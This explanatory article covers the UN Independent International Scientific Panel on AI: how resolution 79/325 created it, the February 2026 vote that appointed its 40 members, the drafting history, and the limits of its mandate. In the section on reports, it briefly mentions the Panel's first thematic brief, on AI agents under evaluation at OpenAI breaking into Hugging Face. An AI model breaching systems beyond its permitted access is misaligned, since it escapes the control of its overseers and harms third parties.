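# The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the February 2026 vote that appointed it

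## What the General Assembly decided on 12 February 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess research on AI for the United Nations. On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed its first members, for terms that began that day and end on 11 February 2029. The vote was 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the UN press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended the 40 people in a single list, which the Assembly accepted unchanged.

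A body of this kind assesses existing research and reports to governments what scientists know and where they disagree, but runs no experiments of its own. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, places the new Panel in the same tradition. The Panel's main product is a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

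In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres called the day "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI". He said that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and that their work would let all member states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. This equality is in access to information. A ministry with no AI researchers can read the same assessment as a ministry in Washington or Beijing, though it will still have fewer chips, models and engineers.

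### Creating the Panel and appointing its members

The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025 and chose its members by vote on 12 February 2026. News reports often treat these two decisions as one.

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), founded the Panel. It also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and others at which the Panel presents its report. The adoption, in August 2025, took a few seconds. In the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, the presiding officer asks whether the Assembly wishes to adopt the draft, hears no objection and declares it adopted.

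Consensus in this sense means that no state forced a vote, even if some disliked parts of the text. A state can let a text pass and then "disassociate" from all or part of it, which records its disagreement without blocking the decision. Argentina disassociated from the whole of resolution 79/325. The United States disassociated only from its references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The American delegate warned against global bodies gaining undue influence over AI governance and described the Panel as non-binding. The delegate also thanked Costa Rica and Spain, which had led the negotiations, for bringing the text to consensus.

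The February decision carried out paragraph 3 of resolution 79/325, under which the Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates and recommends 40 of them, and the Assembly then appoints the members. The vote settled who would sit on the Panel until 2029. It did not change the Panel's tasks or powers, or approve any policy on AI. If the list had failed, the resolution would still have stood, but the Panel would have had no members.

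Some press reports confuse the Panel's creation with the appointment of its members. The Assembly's 117–2 vote in February was on the list of members, and governments never voted on whether the Panel should exist. Yenişafak's *UN establishes global AI scientific panel; US votes no, Türkiye secures seat* (2026) nevertheless had the Assembly approving the Panel's "creation" by 117 votes. An Associated Press report in Newsday described Guterres as the man "who established the panel", although the Assembly did that. The confusion is understandable because the United States used the February meeting to object to the Panel itself as well as to the list. Its delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", six months after her government had let the founding text through.

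### What an Assembly decision can do

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, and each has one vote, whatever its size or wealth. Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, in the United Nations' *Chapter IV*, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and "may make recommendations" to members about it. The United Nations University's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024) explains, in its discussion of peace and security, that lawyers and diplomats understand these recommendations as non-binding, because the Charter gives mandatory powers only to the Security Council and the International Court of Justice. The Assembly therefore cannot compel states on AI research any more than it can on questions of war.

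The General Assembly can do more than give advice on the UN's internal affairs. It approves the UN budget, elects members of other UN bodies and may set up subsidiary organs, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. Appointing people to a UN panel is also an internal act, and the 40 candidates became members as soon as the presiding officer read out the result. No government has to accept the Panel's findings, including the 117 that voted yes, and the two that voted no are as free as any other to use them.

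### Who asked for a vote, and on what

The Assembly adopts most resolutions without a vote, as it did resolution 79/325, after governments have negotiated a text that none of them wants to contest. Appointments can also be made without a vote. At the same meeting on 12 February, just before it turned to the Panel, the Assembly appointed two people this way, one of them American, to the Joint Inspection Unit, which audits and investigates the UN system.

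For the Panel, the United States asked for a recorded vote, in which the UN writes down how each country voted. Rule 87 of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* lets any delegation request one without the support of others. The request does not block or delay the decision, but it replaces silent approval with a public list, and every government in the room has to press a button or visibly decline to. The American delegate announced that her country would vote no and urged others to do the same, but only Paraguay did.

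Several supporters would have preferred no vote. The Group of 77 (2026), the negotiating bloc of developing countries, said in a joint statement with China that it backed the Secretary-General's list and regretted the call for a vote. Mexico regretted that the request for a vote covered "the list as a whole".

The presiding officer put all 40 candidates to the Assembly as one question, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly*, an automatic transcript of the February meeting. Governments could accept or refuse the whole list, but could not reject individual candidates. The procedure differed from an Assembly election, where the rules require a secret ballot and forbid nominations. The Secretary-General had chosen the candidates, there were no competing candidates, and the ballot was open.

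Ukraine abstained, and its delegate said that the country supported the Panel but had serious reservations about one member, an expert whom Russia had nominated. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so abstaining was a way to object to him without voting against the rest. The rules allow a delegation to request separate votes on parts of a proposal, but none did. Paraguay and Tunisia did not speak at the meeting, so they gave no explanation of their votes there.

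The vote count is therefore only a rough measure of governments' views. A government could have voted yes because it was enthusiastic about all 40 experts, because it supported the Panel despite private doubts about some of them, or only because it saw no reason to side with the United States on this issue.

### How to read 117 to 2

The Assembly decides questions like this one by a simple majority of the members "present and voting", and its rules treat members that abstain as not voting. Of the 119 votes that counted, the list needed 60 and received 117, or 98%. It would also have met the two-thirds majority that the Charter requires for important questions, which would have been 80 votes.

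The 117 states that voted in favour make up about 61% of the UN's 193 members. Counting the two abstentions, 121 states took a recorded position and 72 did not. The Associated Press wrote that the Assembly voted "overwhelmingly", which is true of the states that voted.

Some members are normally absent from Assembly votes. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026) lists how Switzerland voted in the same Assembly session and gives the totals for other votes that spring. Subtracting each total from 193 shows how many members took no position. The table also includes a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, from the August 2025 meeting that created the Panel.

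| Subject of the vote | Date | Yes–no–abstain | Members with no recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the AI Panel | 12 February 2026 | 117–2–2 | 72 |
| Cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States | 26 August 2025 | 114–1–19 | 59 |
| International Wellness Day | 10 March 2026 | 143–1–0 | 49 |
| Meeting on road safety | 10 March 2026 | 149–1–0 | 43 |
| International Coffee Day | 10 March 2026 | 150–1–1 | 41 |
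| Review of UN mandates | 31 March 2026 | 168–4–0 | 21 |
| Declaration on the trafficking of enslaved Africans | 25 March 2026 | 123–3–52 | 15 |

Governments may miss a vote for reasons other than opposition; 41 did not vote on International Coffee Day. Small missions have few diplomats and many meetings, and may skip a vote whose result is not in doubt. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote. Nine days before the Panel vote, Venezuela and eight other countries were in that position, according to Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026), but they account for only a small part of the 72 members that did not vote.

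The best evidence that absent countries did not oppose the list is that the Group of 77 had just endorsed it. The bloc has about 134 members, more than the total number of yes votes, and some of those votes came from American allies in Europe and Asia. Many members of the bloc therefore did not vote for the list, but only Paraguay and the United States voted against it.

Still, 72 is the highest figure in the table, and the comparison does not explain why. Some governments may have stayed away to avoid choosing publicly between the Group of 77 and the United States, which had asked them to vote no. Nothing said at the meeting confirms or rules this out, so it is fairest to count the 72 as neither support nor opposition.

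Far more governments, 183 in all, recorded a position in a later vote. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported. The Russian draft concerned support for the Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026; "UN General Assembly committee approves Russian draft resolution on AI"). There were 55 more votes against than in February, but opposing the draft did not necessarily mean opposing the Panel. The European Union, which had welcomed the Panel's members in February, was among those that objected to the November draft. Still, the two votes suggest that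 agreement on 40 names did not extend to the UN's wider role in AI.

### What governments and critics disagree about

The American objection raises the question of whether the UN should be involved in AI at all. The Panel may only assess evidence, so the answer depends largely on whether one sees its assessments as neutral information or as the groundwork for UN rules.

The governments that want a UN panel disagree about how much influence they should have over it. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a way to guide the Panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed anything that would let governments influence it. The same split appeared in the February speeches, with Iran wanting the selection of members to be "intergovernmental in its nature" and the United Kingdom wanting a Panel free from outside influence, including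 the UN's own.

Pressure on the Panel could come from companies as well as governments. Companies fund much of the research that the Panel has to judge, and Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. A rule that protects the Panel's independence from states may do nothing to protect it from the industry it studies.

The International AI Safety Report, a separate scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, already reviews research on the most general AI systems. To be needed, a second assessment has to offer governments something the first does not, such as a wider range of subjects or a membership that more countries regard as their own.

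## How the proposal became a resolution, 2023 to 2025

Proposals for an expert body on AI modelled on the IPCC go back at least to December 2018, when Canada and France announced an "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence". It became the Global Partnership on AI, which started work in 2020 with 15 members, most of them rich. The idea spread in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a subject for heads of government. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, described four bodies that governments might set up. One was a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would seek agreement on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. The others would set standards, widen access to the technology and do safety research. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who now co-chairs the Panel, was a co-author.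 In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC.

### The Advisory Body and the promise of September 2024

Guterres brought the question into the UN in October 2023 by appointing the High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), 39 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. Its first recommendation was an international scientific panel of experts serving in a personal capacity. They would survey AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties once a year and issue shorter papers in between, including on emerging risks.

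The Advisory Body argued that knowledge of AI was changing quickly and was unevenly spread, so governments needed an impartial source they could all consult. It also found that most countries had no part in existing efforts. Seven countries belonged to all seven of the prominent AI initiatives it examined outside the UN, and 118 belonged to none.

*UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) describes the Advisory Body's proposals for a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a global AI fund to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Governments committed only to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Advisory Body's final report had appeared only three days earlier, too late to have prompted these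 commitments. Its interim report of December 2023 probably had more influence, since drafts of the Compact already included a scientific panel by the spring of 2024.

In the Compact, governments committed to establishing within the UN "a multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with balanced geographic representation". The Panel was to improve scientific understanding of AI by assessing the evidence on its effects, dangers and benefits, and to build on initiatives and research networks that already existed. The Compact did not specify how many experts would sit on the Panel, who would choose them or whether governments would have any say in their work. It left those matters to a separate negotiation, which the President of the General Assembly was to organise.

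### Eight months of drafting

In November 2024 the Assembly's President, Philémon Yang, appointed the UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, as co-facilitators, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). They chaired the talks and wrote the drafts, but they needed the other governments' agreement. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China. Kenya represented the bloc in the negotiations, according to the bloc's statement at the adoption, which is on the Group of 77 website.

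The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, a calendar of the talks, begins with a consultation on 17 January 2025. On 19 March, the co-facilitators issued a zero draft, UN diplomats' term for the first full text. Delegations reviewed it in five meetings and the first revision in three more. Three further revisions had appeared by 17 July.

People outside government had little access to these meetings. Rahimi-Midani counts two invitations in eight months, each for a couple of hours. The calendar likewise lists two events for outside groups, a consultation in February and an information session in April. Organisations could also send written comments for three weeks in February. In June, *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, reported serious concerns about whether the Panel and the Global Dialogue would be transparent and rooted in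 human rights.

The table tracks the provisions that changed most. It includes the Dialogue because governments negotiated both bodies in the same text, so a dispute over the Dialogue could delay the Panel.

| Draft (2025) | Size | Who would choose the members | Regular link to governments | Political result planned for the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | 60, in two committees | Secretary-General appoints 20; Assembly elects 40 | None beyond the election | Co-chairs' summary |
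| Revision 1, 15 May | 40 | A committee of 20, half of it elected by governments | A Plenary on AI, meeting twice a year | Declaration adopted by the Assembly |
| Revision 2, 4 June | 40 | Secretary-General recommends; Assembly appoints | One discussion a year in the Assembly | Chapter in the review of the Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June | 40 | Secretary-General recommends; Assembly appoints | Up to two discussions a year | Assembly resolution on AI governance |
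| Revision 4, 17 July | 40 | Secretary-General recommends; Assembly appoints | Up to two discussions a year | Negotiated declaration |
| Adopted text, 26 August | 40 | Secretary-General recommends; Assembly appoints | Up to two discussions a year | Consultations on "common understandings" |

### Who would choose the experts

The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, reproduced the zero draft alongside its own comments (ICC, 2025). Under that draft, the Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 to define the research areas and oversee everything the Panel published. Governments, voting in the General Assembly, would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups. This committee would have less power, since its members would only "contribute to" work that the experts led.

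In May the co-facilitators replaced the two committees with a single Panel of 40. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy, an Independent Appointment Committee would pick the members. The Secretary-General would appoint ten people to this committee, and governments would now nominate and elect the other ten. The election would take place in the Plenary on AI, a new General Assembly body that would meet twice a year. The Panel would report its progress to the Plenary, which would discuss the Panel's work and give input.

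In the second revision, on 4 June, the co-facilitators removed the Appointment Committee and the Plenary, which had been in the draft for less than three weeks. Instead, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. This change led to the all-or-nothing vote of February 2026. The co-facilitators' covering letter, United Nations (2025), attributes the new text to governments' edits and to "bridging proposals" on points where governments disagreed.

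### The quarrel over a link to governments

Tony Oweke recalls a dispute centred on these provisions in his Council on Foreign Relations article. Everyone wanted an independent panel but disagreed about whether independence ruled out a role for governments. Developing countries wanted more say in nominations and what Oweke calls a "tenuous link" to the Panel's administration, while richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

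Oweke's account gives one side of the negotiations, and "tenuous" understates the Plenary's role in the May draft. Governments meeting there would have elected half of the people who chose the experts, and would then have heard from the Panel twice a year. But in CADE's summary, the Plenary has no power to approve or change the Panel's findings, whereas IPCC governments approve the summaries of that panel's reports line by line.

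Speeches at the adoption support Oweke's outline. According to the United Nations transcript, Iran's delegate regretted that the text "largely disregarded" priorities that the Group of 77 and China had set out in a letter. The delegate named the plenary, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for people from developing countries. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said scientific independence had been the EU's priority from the beginning. The United Kingdom wanted members who would act independently of governments and other interested parties.

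Both sides had serious concerns. A ministry may see little reason to trust a report by experts it did not help choose or hear from, especially if most of them come from a few rich countries. But governments that help pick the experts and regularly comment on their work can put pressure on them. Suspicion of China may have strengthened opposition to a link with governments. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that China had worked with Group of 77 countries on the Compact and promoted "state-centric governance". Oweke does not mention this possible motive.

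The richer countries won on the Plenary, but the developing countries kept some influence over appointments, because the UN General Assembly would make the final decision on the list and the Secretary-General would have to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. The "due consideration" wording was in doubt until the last weeks. In the second and third revisions it covered nominations from states "and other nominations". It was missing from the fourth revision, in which the co-facilitators had put a reference to candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. The adopted text restored it for states alone, so governments are the only nominators the resolution singles out.

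The limit on members from one country had a similar history. In the third revision the co-facilitators allowed at most two members of the same nationality. In July they replaced this with a limit of two from the same affiliation, meaning the same company, university or other institution. The final text has both limits. Restoring the nationality limit matters most to countries with large AI industries, such as the United States and China, which could otherwise have supplied more than two members from different institutions. Britain's delegate insisted that the nationality limit was only for geographic balance and did not create "country slots".

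### A narrower task

The early plans would have given the Panel a more active role. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), in which the co-facilitators collected ideas from the first consultations, had the Panel scan for future developments, issue early warnings and "initiate targeted research" on gaps in countries' ability to use AI. The zero draft dropped the warnings but still had the Panel analyse these gaps and look for "model biases".

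Two business associations asked for a clearer limit on the Panel's work. ICC wanted the text to make clear that the Panel would summarize existing knowledge from bodies such as the OECD and do no new research. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) proposed that the Panel build on existing research and include industry experts. From May onwards, the drafts confined the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The co-facilitators may have taken this limit from the associations or from governments with the same concern. It also fits the Compact, under which the Panel was to draw on existing initiatives.

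In June the co-facilitators added a requirement that the annual report be "non-prescriptive", so the Panel may assess the evidence for a policy but may not tell governments to adopt it. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the requirement among the main changes from the first revision.

They also excluded military AI in stages. The second revision of the draft General Assembly resolution only recalled that the Compact concerned the "non-military domain". The third applied that limit to the resolution itself, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) points out. By July the exclusion also covered the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. Russia welcomed the exclusion at the adoption, saying that governments were already discussing military AI elsewhere, including in UN talks on autonomous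 weapons.

### The last month

In their 17 July letter enclosing the fourth revision, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), called it the final draft and placed it under "silence procedure" until one o'clock the next afternoon. This meant the text would count as agreed unless a government objected by then. The archive page for the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) includes a fifth revision dated 1 August, so some government almost certainly objected, though it is not clear which one.

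The changes after July offer some clues, but they are mixed. The return of state nominations met a demand of the developing countries, but the text on the Dialogue moved away from what they wanted. The Group of 77 had asked for "a clear outcome", and the third revision before the UN General Assembly would have led to a separate resolution on AI governance. That plan was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), and in July the co-facilitators replaced it with intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration. In the final text, the negotiations became "consultations" and the declaration became "common understandings", which CADE considers the most significant change from the July draft.

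### What governments left vague

Oweke writes that governments could not agree on a full set of principles for the Panel and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The largest gap is in the Panel's rules of procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of member governments decides how experts handle conflicts of interest, prepare reports and reach decisions. Governments dropped the Plenary on AI and did not replace it with another body to write such rules, and Oweke concludes that the Panel's chairs and vice-chairs must write them. The countries that opposed a government link could accept this, but developing countries lost the forum where they would have discussed the rules.

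The phrase "due consideration" also suited governments that disagreed about how members should be selected. It requires the Secretary-General to look seriously at a government's nominee but sets no quota and gives the nominee no priority. Iran could keep arguing that selection should remain "under the authority of member states", while Britain could support the same text as the basis for choosing people on merit.

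Governments were also unwilling to give the support work to a single UN office. The zero draft had named the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, but the co-facilitators deleted all three names in June. Under the adopted text, the Secretary-General is to draw on the whole UN system, including its agencies' existing working group on AI. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and that governments did not want to entrust the Panel to ODET alone.

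The cost was also uncertain when the Assembly met to adopt the text. A UN official estimated part of it at $12,800 for 2025 and $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026. Those figures left out travel, for which the UN expected voluntary contributions, and meetings whose time, place and format were still undecided. Britain's delegate said it was regrettable that states could not have "full clarity" on the cost.

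Chatham House also raised a question about technology with both civilian and military uses. An AI system that finds weaknesses in software can help protect a hospital or attack one. The resolution excludes military AI but has no test for deciding when research on such a system falls outside the Panel's task.

### The adoption on 26 August 2025

The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, and the speeches afterwards showed how far governments had compromised. Denmark said that the process had been "tougher than expected" and that the EU was not entirely satisfied with the result. The Group of 77 and China joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility did not mean it would give up its main priorities, above all help for developing countries in building their own AI capacity. Argentina disassociated itself, as it had earlier from the Pact for the Future and its annexes. Chatham House,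 which wrote of "full consensus", and Rahimi-Midani, who wrote of agreement among all 193 member states, both leave this out.

The United States let the text pass but put its reservations on record. Its delegate objected in particular to the plan for common understandings on AI governance, saying they were unnecessary and would make it harder to keep the Dialogue a place for "open and frank discussions". The United States formally disassociated itself only from the language on gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, not from the paragraph on common understandings, and its delegate did not object to the Panel's creation.

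The American delegation did not ask for a recorded vote when the General Assembly created the Panel, though it could have. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that it asked for one a few minutes later, on the next item, a resolution on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, and was the only delegation to vote against.

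## What resolution 79/325 allows the Panel to do

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 has twelve numbered paragraphs over four pages. The first three deal with the Panel, the next five with the Global Dialogue, and the last four with support, funding and review for both. The resolution is fairly exact about what the Panel must deliver and when, but contains almost nothing on how the Panel's 40 members should agree on a text.

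### Members and offices

The 40 members serve for three years "in their personal capacity". They speak only for themselves, even if a government nominated them or a technology company pays their salary. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and excludes employees of the UN system. These limits apply to "selected candidates", so the Secretary-General had to observe them when he drew up the list. The resolution does not cover members who later move to a company that already has two people on the Panel, and it has no rules for replacing members who resign or reappointing those whose terms end.

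Candidates must commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing. Once appointed, they become UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without joining its staff. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

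The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, according to the Panel's *FAQ*. The members may also elect up to three vice-chairs, taking geographical and gender balance into account, but the list of members in the July report shows none. The only task the resolution gives specifically to the co-chairs is to meet the General Assembly on the Panel's behalf.

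The Panel may set up working groups "as needed" and consult outside experts informally. It now has seven groups, which Bengio described to governments on 19 June 2026 in the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript. They cover:

- advances in AI science
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
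- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the working groups they wanted to join, and any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say. All 40 members also met weekly. After gathering in Madrid in April, they added a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Any member could attend its meetings too, which made it harder for a few people to control the wording. But members may still not have had equal influence, because most already had two or three Panel meetings a week and all of them are volunteers with other jobs or commitments.

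### Reports, briefs and updates

The resolution describes the Panel's yearly report as a "summary report including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". Read literally, this wording makes the briefs part of the annual report. The Panel instead treats them as separate papers that it can publish at any time, and it issued the first on 21 September 2026. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief as an assessment of how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the literal reading, governments would have waited until May 2027 for the brief.

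The words "as it deems necessary" leave the choice of subjects to the Panel. Governments can suggest subjects, and in June the European Union proposed nine, including AI's effects on children, jobs and the environment. Children and the environment are also on the Panel's list of planned briefs, but it is not required to write about either.

The co-chairs update the General Assembly and "hear views" up to twice a year. More than 30 delegations spoke at the first of these meetings, on 19 June. The Panel was due to publish its preliminary report only 12 days later, so the governments' comments came too late to shape much of it. They could have more effect on the next report, which is still some months away.

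### How the calendar ties the Panel to the Global Dialogue

The Panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue, which lasts up to two days and is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", such as companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, alongside a UN conference already taking place there. The Assembly's President appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, who choose its main topics and write a summary. Participants can discuss the Panel's findings, but the resolution gives them no power to approve or change those findings.

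| Date | Event | What it means for the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | Panel's first meeting | Members elect the co-chairs |
| 19 June 2026 | First update to the Assembly | Governments ask questions |
| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary report | Panel publishes its first assessment |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | Panel presents the preliminary report |
| 21 September 2026 | First thematic brief | Panel publishes between annual reports |
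| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | First full annual report due |
| September 2027 | Review of the Global Digital Compact | Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms |
| 11 February 2029 | End of the members' terms | Assembly needs to have appointed a new Panel |

The Dialogue's dates act as the Panel's deadlines. For the first session, the members had less than four months between their first meeting and publication, so they called the result a preliminary report. Bengio told governments that the first annual report would follow in 2027. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* web page ties the annual report to the New York session in May 2027, ten months after the preliminary report. The resolution sets no dates for Dialogues after 2027.

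The Dialogue has less formal influence on the Panel. In July the Panel said it would take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", though the resolution requires neither. The Assembly could add a task through another resolution, but if a single government asked for an assessment, the members would have to be careful, since they have promised not to take instructions from governments.

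The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, to inform the review of the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Assembly's President appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs on 16 October. The article suggests that they use the Panel's work to guide the consultations. If they do, governments will be negotiating over priorities drawn partly from the Panel's evidence, and may therefore read its next report more critically.

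At the review in September 2027, the Assembly "may" also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue on their present terms. The members will then be 19 months into their three-year terms, and governments will have one preliminary report, one annual report and some briefs by which to judge their work. The resolution sets no expiry date for the Panel, so it does not need a new vote in 2027 to continue.

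### Evidence without recommendations

The Panel is limited to existing research. It has no mandate to test AI models itself and no right to demand data from the companies that build them. If nobody has studied a question, the Panel can only point out the gap. Bengio told governments that studies of AI's effects take months or years, while companies release the technology without waiting for the results. In the July report, the Panel lists several questions it cannot yet answer with confidence, such as whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies.

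The annual report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may report, for example, that current tests miss some risks of AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. It cannot tell governments to ban these agents or require a licence for them, and it cannot set or enforce rules itself.

At the June meeting, the Group of 77 and China asked whether the report would go further and contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", especially for developing countries. India wanted the Panel to avoid "policy prescription". Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations because doing so would politicise it very quickly. He said that weighing the evidence against each country's values was a job for the Global Dialogue.

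The line between informing governments and advising them is harder to keep in practice. In its July report, the Panel calls for more sustained discussions between AI developers, governments and scientists, and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting them. This wording leaves governments free to choose another host. But governments disagree about how large a role the UN should have in AI, and one that is sceptical of a larger role could reasonably read the passage as advice.

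### The military exclusion

The resolution's preamble confines the work of both bodies to "the non-military domain" of AI. A preamble normally gives background and reasons, but this wording is firm, and the Panel treats it as an explicit restriction. The Panel's July report leaves out military uses of AI and lethal autonomous weapons. In June, Russia reminded the co-chairs to keep to the non-military field.

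The Panel also applies the exclusion to the misuse of chemical and biological technologies "to the extent that they concern military domain". Suppose researchers test whether an AI model can guide someone with little training through the steps of making a dangerous virus. The Panel may assess the study if the concern is that terrorists could use the model, but it considers the risk that a government could use the same model in a weapons programme to be outside its mandate. Its July report lists chemical and biological misuse by "non-State actors" as a subject that needs more evidence.

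The two cases involve the same model, test and result, and differ only in the expected user and purpose. A laboratory test cannot show who will eventually use the model. Some cases also fall in between, such as an armed group with a government's backing or an army laboratory that studies how to protect civilians. The July report has no criteria for sorting them, so the members have to decide case by case.

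Bengio drew a similar line for cyberattacks. He said the Panel had not covered military applications, but that criminals and terrorists could use the same AI capabilities. This approach lets the Panel assess much of the evidence on dangerous uses of AI. But its account of biological risk leaves out the weapons programmes of states, which have far more money and staff than most terrorist groups, and a ministry could mistake that account for a complete one.

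### What the text leaves open

Panel members must take part in review, but the resolution does not require outside scientists or governments to check a draft. According to the Panel's FAQ, its findings need no UN approval. Bengio said in June that the Panel might set up a way to consult more experts and stakeholders, which suggests that it had no regular system for the first report. Tony Oweke writes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The resolution sets no separate standard for them. The Panel released its first brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York, so speed clearly mattered.

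The members agreed in Madrid on how to handle disagreement over the report. When drafting ended, each member could read the whole report and either sign off on it or refuse. The report would have recorded any refusal at the end, but nobody refused, and a single member could not have blocked publication.

The July report carries a disclaimer that it represents "a broad consensus" and that none of the 40 members is expected to endorse every point. Bengio said that the members sometimes kept to points on which a "sufficient majority" agreed, but did not give a number. Ressa said that members could object to particular wording and that their dissent "stays visible", but the published report does not attach objections to individual findings, so the dissent seems to be visible mainly inside the Panel. She also warned governments that the text was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because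 the need for consensus had pulled it towards the centre.

Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. The resolution does not name anyone to assess the disclosures, require their publication or bar members from working on chapters that affect their employers. When the EU asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest, Ressa cited the continuing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on access to meetings and documents. She added that members discussed concerns about undue influence openly among themselves. Those discussions may help members, but they don't allow outsiders to check how a particular case was handled.

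The Secretary-General must support the Panel "within existing resources and mandates", so the resolution provides no new budget. It encourages governments, companies, foundations and others to contribute voluntarily, on condition that their contributions are public. An AI company could therefore openly help fund the body that assesses its products. The resolution does not mention pay for the members. In June, Bengio credited the Madrid meeting with much of the Panel's progress and asked governments to keep funding such meetings.

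### Rules of procedure

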